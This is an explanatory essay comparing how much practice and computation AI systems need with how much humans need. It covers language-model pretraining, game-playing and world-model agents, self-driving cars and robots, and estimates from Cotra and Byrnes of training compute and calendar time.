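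A model can also write more training text for itself. In 2025, Yang and colleagues searched a collection of documents for pairs on similar subjects and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then mixed new documents written by this model with the originals. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters learned more from this mixture than from repeating the originals. On question answering, they achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. The new documents add no facts about the world, but they can present the same idea in several ways.

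Training on data that contains no language can help a model learn language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to the state of their neighbours. Each grid followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier states to predict the next ones. After about 160 million tokens of automata, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random weights. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Training on automata seems to give the network a better prior for finding patterns in context.

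None of these methods comes close to closing the gap. Savings of 8.5 times from unlimited size, 4 times from repetition and 1.6 times from automata would multiply to about 54 times if they were independent, but in practice they probably overlap. Most of the methods also require extra computation, so they reduce the experience a model needs but not necessarily the calendar time it takes to learn.

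### OpenAI's falling loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that its pretraining was improving unusually fast. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the loss of models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they hadn't trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

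Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Under the Chinchilla formula, steady growth in model size and data makes the loss fall more and more slowly. Unless the data are misleading, OpenAI must have increased the scale of its training faster than before or found better methods.

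Bigger models and better methods can help a model learn more from each token, but simply adding text doesn't. The chart doesn't show how much each of these three factors contributed. It plots the loss by date, though Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred it plotted against training computation. Raschka also mentions that developers can gain by adjusting the amount of code in the training text. Because OpenAI measures the loss on code, adding code could lower it without making the model a more efficient learner in general.

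One fairly ordinary explanation for the timing comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved this problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and much more computing power at once. If that's right, better methods account for part of the fall, but they built up gradually and only look sudden on the chart.

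The measurements may also exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the figures don't correct for this, some of the earlier progress could be missing from them. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

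Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

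OpenAI could test whether its models have become more data-efficient by training one model with its 2022 methods and another with its 2026 methods on the same text. If the newer model reached the older model's final loss after a tenth of the tokens, the newer methods would be ten times as data-efficient on that text.

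## Games, robots and driving: how much practice machines need

Language models learn mostly from existing text. A system that learns by acting has to produce its own experience by trying things and seeing what happens. Early systems of this kind needed an enormous amount of practice.

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero took nine hours, using 5,000 chips to generate the games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours and roughly 19 million games.

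A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the game in 2019, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. An essay on LessWrong estimates that it then practised against itself for some 13,300 years of game time. Twelve learners each took in about 25,000 new steps a second for 44 days, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of the game on average, so the whole system gathered experience about 110,000 times as fast as one player could.

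The programs may have needed less practice than the totals DeepMind used. Simulated games are easy to run, so DeepMind had little reason to limit them.

### How a learned simulator replaces practice

A program can save real practice by building a world model, which is a learned simulator of its environment. EfficientZero V2, described by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *EfficientZero V2*, learns a video game in a repeating cycle:

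1. It plays for a while and stores the screens, actions and rewards.
2. It trains one network to turn a screen into a compact description *s*, and another to predict the reward and the next description from *s* and an action. The stored experience supplies the correct answers.
3. Before each real move, it tries several actions inside this model, drops the less promising ones and looks further ahead with the rest.
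4. It trains its policy, the network that proposes moves, to prefer the move this search recommended.
5. It returns to old experience and works out again what each situation was worth, using its current model and policy.

To judge a situation, the program imagines *H* steps and adds up

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*H*−1)*r*_(*H*−1) + γ^*H* · *v*

where the *r*s are the predicted rewards, *v* is its estimate of everything that comes later, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. It averages this sum over many imagined futures.

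Revisiting old experience helps because it comes from a time when the program played much worse. Suppose that early in training the program reached a good position and then blundered. The recorded score makes the position look bad, but the improved program can simulate play from there to find what the position is worth at its current strength.

The method depends on an accurate model, and small errors build up as the program predicts further ahead. *Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that slightly smooths a sandbar and ends up predicting an oasis. To limit these errors, Wang and colleagues rely on real rewards early in training, when the model is still inaccurate.

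### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little practice is Atari 100k, which covers 26 old video games. A program gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the usual way of scoring it:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human player scores 1. The player is not an expert and, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), learns each game under the same practice limit.

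EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but it beat the human on only 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
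| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack alone contribute about 40% of the total behind the mean, so the median is a better guide to typical performance.

The program did best at games that call for quick reactions and reward them often. It lost to the human in games where rewards are rare or depend on much earlier actions (Private Eye, Seaquest, Frostbite), in games where the player must explore a maze (Ms. Pac-Man, Alien, Amidar, Hero), and in Freeway, which requires patient timing. On nine of the eleven games it lost, none of the other programs Wang and colleagues listed beat the human either. People have an advantage in such games because they can guess what a key or a ladder is for before trying it.

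The test also leaves out the games that would probably be hardest for programs. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that none of the 26 games requires advanced exploration or memory.

Their own results show how much computation further gains can take. They started from an older program, BBF, which doesn't plan with a world model, and trained five copies of its network, averaging their outputs. The average over the middle half of the scores rose from 0.84 to 0.96, for about eight times the computation. When they instead made a single network about five times as large, the average fell to 0.72 and the computation rose 14-fold.

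### Minecraft, from live play to recorded video

Minecraft is a harder test because a player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and craft a series of tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. It learns by practising inside its world model, in imagined sequences about 15 steps long. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of non-stop play at 20 steps a second.

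Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours (about five months of waking life) of recorded play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised in its own simulation and reinforced the actions that led to predicted success.

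In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, but it found diamonds in only 0.7% of games. Its training data came from people who already knew how to play, so it didn't have to discover the steps itself.

The most useful finding for other fields may be that few of the recordings need to include actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it gained 85% to 100% of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure of prediction quality. Video without recorded actions is far easier to find, so a robot's world model might learn mostly from ordinary footage.

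Later results came from easier versions of the task or from systems that started with more knowledge. Wu and colleagues' 2026 world model tracks objects and their relations instead of every pixel. It was the only method they tested that found diamonds within 5 million steps, or about 69 hours of play. But the player started with the necessary tools and could break blocks faster than normal, so we can't compare that figure directly with DreamerV3's 100 million steps.

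In October 2026, four general-purpose AI agents, all copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They took 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times. Each agent had a program running in the game about 40% of the time, so together they were active for roughly 44 player-hours. The median human takes 45 hours to finish the main story.

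The agents had never trained by playing Minecraft as Dreamer did, but their training text included a great deal about it. They played on Easy difficulty and controlled their characters by writing code, which gave them the exact position of everything, even behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues also report only one run. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can turn general knowledge into skilled action with little practice, but it is weak evidence about how fast a model learns a game it knows nothing about.

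### Games that nobody has seen before

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with pretrained language models and with EfficientZero V2, which learned from scratch, on simple games whose rules players had to discover. The best language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more. Once EfficientZero V2 had learned a level, it could win again in a median of 40 steps, close to the human median of 32. Most of its extra practice therefore went into finding out how the game worked.

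The language models had some help, including a text description of the screen and general hints about games of this type. Even the most successful model solved only 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for the human players.

Newer models do better, at least in text. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 invented games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Each player had five or ten attempts at a game. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 points over all its attempts, compared with 53.5 for the best human. The human had the higher average best score, 84.3 to 80.1, but the researchers had selected this person on that measure.

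Practice still seems to help in fast visual games. In *AtariBench* (2026), programs trained on the specific game being played came first in 14 of 16 Atari games, ahead of general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These general models are older than the ones that did well in Li and colleagues' games.

### Does imagined practice count?

EfficientZero V2 played each Atari game for two hours, as the human did, but it also simulated many more hours with its own model of the game. In its simulated control tasks, it predicted 32 steps for each decision. If it did the same in Atari, it predicted 3.2 million steps just to choose its moves, equivalent to 64 hours of play. Re-evaluating old experience would add more predicted steps.

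Steven Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count when we compare machines with people. If AlphaZero were shown to need only 100 games with a real simulator and could play the other 40 million "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. A machine's imagined games come on top of its real ones, but a person who replays a chess game in their head isn't taking in much else at the time, so the hours of a human life already include imagined practice.

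*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) counts only practice in the real environment. The program needs this practice to build its model, and the trial and error inside the model doesn't add to the count.

| What we count | EfficientZero V2 | Human player | Who learned from less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the real game | About 2 hours | About 2 hours | A tie on time, with the program ahead in 15 of 26 games |
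| Real and imagined play | 66 hours or more | 2 hours, plus time spent thinking about the game | The human |
| All experience since birth or first training | 66 hours or more | Many years | The program |

The last row is unfair to the human, who also spent those years learning thousands of other things. The human total in the middle row would be higher if people unconsciously ran mental simulations much faster than real life. A commenter asked Byrnes whether they might, and he doesn't find it plausible.

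Whether to count imagined practice depends on the question. We should count it, as Byrnes does, to find out whether an algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain, but not to find out how many patients a surgical robot must operate on before it is competent.

Imagined practice requires computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that training DreamerV3 on two hours of one Atari game took about four hours on a single graphics card. Another world-model program, DIAMOND, took about six days.

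### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, Fortune reported that November. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 9 million hours, or a thousand years of continuous driving.

The teenager also has about 16 years of experience of how objects and people move. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting those years. The ratio depends on the company. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and Waymo's driverless miles represent only about 100 times that much experience. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which would be about 3,600 times as much.

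Neither figure measures how much practice a car needs. Waymo's cars had already learned to drive before they covered those miles without a driver, and Tesla doesn't necessarily train on every mile its customers drive. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, which Byrnes would presumably count. The cars are also held to a higher standard than new human drivers. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which nobody expects of a teenager who has just passed the test.

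The limited memory of the car's computer could also explain part of the gap. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes, which holds at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language models, a smaller network needs far more miles of training data to match a larger one, and eventually more miles stop helping.

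The LessWrong essay estimates about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This larger version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer.

Byrnes thinks that something more basic is missing. He argues that no known general learning algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, then practise in a real car for 30 hours and drive like a human. If one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. This argument is weaker if nobody has done so because the network would be too large for a car, though Byrnes rejects that explanation. A company could test the explanation by training a very large network on limited driving data and letting it drive in a simulator, where the size of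 the computer doesn't matter.

### How fast robots learn

Patel sees the same gap in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks by themselves. This isn't a fair comparison of learning algorithms, because the operator has had a lifetime of practice with their own hands. But the operator's success shows that the robot's body is good enough for many tasks and that it mainly lacks skill.

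The amount of practice matters much more for real robots than for games, because nobody can speed up the physical world. Wang and colleagues cite a system that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to use vision to turn objects of many shapes in a robot hand. A single robot acting ten times a second would need almost four months of non-stop practice to complete that many. At the same rate, 200,000 interactions would take less than six hours.

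EfficientZero V2 learned a range of simulated movements from images with that smaller amount of practice. It scored 912 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole on a cart after 100,000 interactions, but only 385 at making a four-legged body run after 200,000. These skills are much simpler than turning objects in a hand, and a simulated body can't wear out or injure anyone.

World models could reduce how much practice physical robots need. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on video of a real robot, and people could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, flip a bowl and move a towel. The experiment tested the world model but did not test a robot trained inside it. A robot trained this way would still need to practice on real objects, because a small error in how the model simulates grip can make the robot drop a real bowl.

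## From experience to calendar time: speed, copies and serial limits

A robot that practises on real bowls learns at the pace of the real world, while AlphaStar fitted some 13,300 years of StarCraft into 44 days. The difference depends on how much of the learning must happen in sequence, how many copies can share the rest, and how fast each copy runs. A simple formula combines them:

*T* = (*S* + *P*/*n*) / *v*

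*T* is calendar time. *S* is the hours of serial learning, *P* is the hours of learning that copies can share, *n* is the number of copies, and *v* is their speed relative to real time.

Suppose a learner needs 10,000 hours of experience, of which 1,000 are serial. A single copy running nonstop at human speed would take about 14 months. A hundred copies would take 1,000 + 9,000/100 = 1,090 hours, or about 45 days. If the copies also ran at ten times human speed, they would take about 4.5 days.

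Adding copies soon stops helping. A million copies at human speed would still need almost 42 days, because none of them can shorten the 1,000 serial hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Higher speed shortens both kinds of learning, so it matters most for a learner whose experience is mostly serial. With 1,000 copies, 30 years of experience would take:

| Share that is serial | Human speed | 10 times human speed | 100 times human speed |
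|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 years | 3 years | 110 days |
| 10% | 3 years | 111 days | 11 days |
| 1% | 120 days | 12 days | 29 hours |

Learning what a person learns would therefore take a machine decades only if nearly all the learning were serial and the machine ran at about human speed.

### The lifetime anchor

How fast a machine can run depends partly on how much computation each second of experience requires. Ajeya Cotra's lifetime anchor puts this at roughly 10^15 FLOP a second for a human-like learner, or about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years.

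In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which in her forecast would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. If a human lifetime was the right guide at all, her median estimate for the methods of 2020 was 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the computation of a lifetime, though she called that factor somewhat arbitrary. There were several reasons to expect a machine to need more than a person. Neural networks already needed far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also start with helpful priors that a machine would have to learn. And by one brief comparison, people use 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture things as nature uses to make their counterparts.

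Even with this penalty, Cotra gave the anchor little weight, mainly because it made transformative AI look too cheap. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Many companies could have afforded to spend a thousand times as much, and Cotra reasoned that one of them would have done so if that were enough to produce transformative AI.

Grok 4's training later used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra's forecast assumed a gain of only about 30% a year. Five years of threefold gains make training about 243 times as efficient, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP by 2020 standards, a hundred times Cotra's median for this anchor.

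Grok 4 didn't transform the economy, which counts against the median estimate, though Cotra's distribution had a long tail of higher values. It is also evidence only about the kind of network developers train now, and a different learning algorithm might need much less.

### Tasks with slow feedback

Cotra put more weight on estimates that depend on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that runs a company might have to wait years for it.

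Cotra estimated the computation needed for training as

*F* × *H* × 1,700 × *N*^0.8

where *F* is the computation per subjective second, *H* is the horizon in subjective seconds and *N* is the number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × *N*^0.8, is the number of examples the model needs. Doubling the horizon doubles the training, because each example lasts twice as long.

Cotra considered a hypothetical model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. It has 3 billion parameters and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and it takes an hour of play to tell whether it has become a better learner. The formula gives about 65 billion hour-long examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If one second of play were enough to tell, training would take 1/3,600 as much compute.

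Cotra thought that transformative AI would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped human learning over generations lasting months or years, so training a machine to learn that well might involve similar horizons. Depending on the horizon, her median estimates of the training compute for a model somewhat larger than the brain ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

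Slow feedback also increases the serial part of learning. If the feedback for each update takes a subjective year to arrive, 10,000 updates take 10,000 subjective years, no matter how many copies run in parallel. Cotra noted that such a model would have to run much faster than real time, and imagined it living through a few subjective years in a few hours. At one subjective year per hour, 10,000 updates would take 14 months, and the 139,000 updates that Arcee used to train Trinity Large would take almost 16 years.

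Developers may be able to avoid most of this waiting:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later. Children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could learn from having bad teeth.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain them together to make a better decision, and then learn to make that decision directly. AlphaZero learned in a similar way from its own searches.
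- Skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
- Only a few of the things a model must learn may have slow feedback. If 99% of the examples last one step and 1% last 10,000, the average is only about 101 steps.

OpenAI Five, for example, played the video game Dota 2 well with a horizon of about two minutes, even though a game lasts about 20 minutes. It succeeded largely because its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

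Astral Codex Ten argues that a horizon of seconds is now clearly too short for AGI, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. It also calls a horizon of years unlikely, since people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. But the tasks a model can do may be longer than its training horizon. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next token, which gives almost immediate feedback, yet they can now do tasks that take people hours. This supports Cotra's suggestion that short-horizon skills can carry over to longer tasks.

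### From 140 days to a couple of weeks

Steven Byrnes's 2021 reply to Cotra, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually discover it. If so, the amount of data that current networks need is irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain. The argument that companies would already have trained such a system also fails, because researchers haven't found the algorithm yet.

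Byrnes also argues that the thousandfold penalty counts the inefficiency of machines twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP a second is already an estimate of the computation chips would need to match the brain. By his rough calculation, chips would use 200 kilowatts to do this, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage in energy.

Byrnes's best guess is that a machine would need less than 10^24 FLOP, because engineers could program the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

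The double-counting point is a good one for hardware, but engineers might also build a poor version of the brain's algorithm that learns less from each experience. Byrnes sets aside the earliest, hastily built versions, and his assumptions largely rule out this problem in later ones.

To estimate calendar time, Byrnes took AlphaStar's training to be 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, so 30 subjective years would pass at about 80 times real time. Epoch AI lists AlphaStar's training as 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP over 44 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take about 400 days.

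Newer computers make this correction unimportant. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take about six hours, and even Cotra's 10^27 only eight and a half months. The main uncertainty is now whether a brain-like algorithm could use so many chips at once, as Byrnes's estimate assumes.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects going from random weights to the level of an adult human to take even less time, "maybe a couple weeks." He assumes that the machine learns more than 100 times as fast as a person, through faster steps, parallel learning and less wasted time, and that researchers use something like ten H100 AI chips. He says a single gaming graphics card might take many months.

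These assumptions are demanding. Compressing 20 years into two weeks requires a speedup of about 500 times. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP a second in the number format commonly used for training, so ten of them could do about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, or about one-eightieth of the lifetime anchor. The guess therefore depends on Byrnes's view that a brain-like algorithm needs far less computation than Cotra estimates for the brain. Byrnes bases that view on his ideas about what the brain computes.

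Byrnes thinks nobody would start a year-long run when they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster first. But a commenter on his post expects early versions of a new algorithm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If that's right, the first successful run could take most of a year on a computer like the one that trained Grok 3.

### Can copies merge what they learn?

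In the comments under his 2021 post, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. The question is whether a single model could then contain everything the ten copies learned.

Today's neural networks do something similar throughout training. All the copies start with the same weights *w*, and each works out from its own experience how the weights should change. If copy *i* finds the gradient *g*_i, every copy then makes the same update:

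*w* ← *w* − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_n)/*n*

When the copies have equal amounts of data, averaging their updates gives the same update that one learner would make after processing all the data together, so merging loses nothing. Merging is harder if the copies first learn separately for a long time, because their weights drift apart and the average of two good networks can be a bad network. Copies therefore usually merge after every update.

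We don't know whether a brain-like algorithm would let copies merge what they have learned. Animals have no way to merge their brains, so the fact that they don't is little evidence that their learning algorithm rules it out. Copies could also pool recordings of their experience for one central learner to train on, but the calendar time would then depend on how fast that learner can train.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that copies could merge what they learn about unrelated subjects, if they did so often enough. He expects this to reduce the 30 serial years but doesn't know by how much.

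### How large a batch stays useful

Adding copies has diminishing returns, even if they merge perfectly. A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the weights. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√*B*, so 100 times as many examples make the estimate ten times as precise. Once the noise is small, more examples barely change the update.

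A common approximation is that training takes

*U* · (1 + *C*/*B*)

updates, where *U* is the smallest possible number and *C* is the batch size at which the noise is about as strong as the signal. Multiplying by *B* gives the total number of examples, *U* · (*B* + *C*).

| Batch size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of *C* | 10 times | 1.1 times |
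| *C* | 2 times | 2 times |
| Nine times *C* | 1.1 times | 10 times |

Developers can therefore finish sooner by using more copies, but beyond a certain point this requires much more experience and computation. The formula at the start of this section doesn't include this increase, because the amount of shareable learning in it is fixed.

The useful batch size tends to be larger for complicated and varied tasks. GPT-3 trained on batches of a few million tokens in 2020, and Trinity Large used batches of 134 million. An AGI that learned from text, video and many different games at once could probably use even larger ones. In an extreme case from 2021, Geiping and colleagues used all the training data in every update and trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 updates, compared with 117,000 for the usual small batches. With unlimited chips, the large batches could cut the calendar time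 by a factor of 39.

People, by contrast, seem to learn quickly from one experience at a time. If a brain-like algorithm can learn reliably from a single example, averaging over thousands may add little. Such an algorithm would need less experience than today's networks, but more of its learning might be serial.

### Communication between chips

A large learner has to run on many chips, which can work only as fast as they can exchange information. Byrnes considered a benchmark of how quickly supercomputers pass messages around a network. A comparison by the research group AI Impacts suggested that the best machines of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain in real time. If communication at that speed were the true limit, training could take decades.

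Byrnes thinks the comparison greatly overstates the traffic between chips, because most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips shared the simulation of a brain, each would simulate a cube of tissue about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most signals would stay inside one cube. He counted only the long fibres and the short ones that cross a boundary, and found a few thousand times less traffic than in the original comparison. Another way of estimating the number of short fibres gives a figure 17 times higher, but the traffic would still be more than 100 times lower than in the original comparison.

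Byrnes also argues, less convincingly, that because chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at running things in parallel and still get a hundredfold speedup. But each of the 400 chips would have to do the work of about 200 million neurons, which would use up much of that advantage.

Developers have already spread training over large distances. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 each trained on several separate computing clusters. Chips in different clusters exchange data more slowly than chips in the same one, but engineers can partly work around this limit, at least for models like these.

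### Subjects that build on each other

A student needs multiplication before exponents, and exponents before most of higher mathematics. Extra copies of the student can learn cooking or history in the meantime, but they can't shorten this sequence. An education therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of prerequisites.

The longest chain of prerequisites is probably much shorter than a childhood, because people spend most of their time on other things. If it took 10,000 hours, a machine running at 100 times human speed would finish it in about four days. Prerequisites would cause a long delay only if the machine couldn't run much faster than a person.

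Language models also seem to depend less on the order of material than students do. Their training mixes simple and advanced texts, and putting the simple ones first didn't help in the BabyLM challenge. Models may need many repetitions partly because a topic often appears in training before they have learned its prerequisites.

### Experience that only the real world can supply

Faster chips don't make a bowl fall faster or a person talk faster. We can add this kind of experience to the formula:

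*T* = *R*/*m* + (*S* + *P*/*n*)/*v*

*R* is the hours of experience that only the real world can supply, and *m* is the number of robots or conversations that can share them. The formula assumes that the real-world part comes before or after the rest. If the system needs 10,000 hours of real practice and 1,000 robots can share them, this part takes ten hours. If one robot must do it all, it takes 14 months, however fast the chips are.

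Byrnes considers the possibility that AGI can be reached only by having a robot spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects and chatting with people. At 30,000 hours, this would take about three and a half years without a break. He thinks it highly unlikely that AGI would need that much real-world practice. He expects developers to use videos, books and virtual reality, with a little real-world practice at the end, and points out that people who have spent their lives in the real world learn to get around in virtual reality very quickly.

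People adapt quickly to a simulation, but that doesn't show that a machine would adapt as quickly to reality. For general intelligence, though, it may not matter much if the machine is clumsy at first.

Copies can talk to each other at high speed, but they have to wait to find out how a living person will respond to something new. Work that unfolds over months, such as managing a team, also gives its most informative feedback slowly. Cotra concluded that a model with horizons of several years could get only a tiny fraction of its training from interaction with people.

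### How long real training runs last

Developers have increased computation mainly by doing more of it each day. These figures come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

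Grok 3's training used over 1,100 times as much computation as GPT-3's but lasted only six times as long. The longest runs often used relatively little computation. Falcon-180B took 180 days with a tenth of Llama 3.1's computation, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025 with less than 1% of Grok 3's. OpenAI Five, from 2019, had the longest run in Epoch AI's list, at 296 days.

The economic case for waiting instead of starting a very long run comes from a simple model. Suppose a developer wants to finish training by a certain date with a fixed budget, and buys all the chips at the start. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run that lasts *L* years delivers an amount proportional to

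*L* · e^(−*gL*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, estimated *g* at 0.281 for chips alone, which gives a limit of 3.6 years. Better algorithms raise *g* to 0.822 and lower the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, which lowers the limit to 6.5 months. In May 2026, the researchers added a case in which the developer can add new chips during the run but can't change the algorithm, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

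The limit of about nine months mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's newer estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. These rates give *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4, so 1/*g* is about 8.6 months. Faster progress would shorten the limit. Epoch AI projected that frontier runs would reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

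That projection assumes training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year. But the largest runs in Epoch AI's list stayed at about 90 to 100 days from GPT-4 to Grok 3, so most of the growth may have happened before 2023. If so, developers would reach the limit later than projected, or not at all.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues point out that hardware breaks and that errors can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. When Meta trained its OPT model, failures interrupted the run at least every day or two. A company that rents its chips can wait and then use many more of them for a shorter time. Long projects are also risky because future methods and budgets are uncertain, and competitors' new products add pressure to finish sooner.

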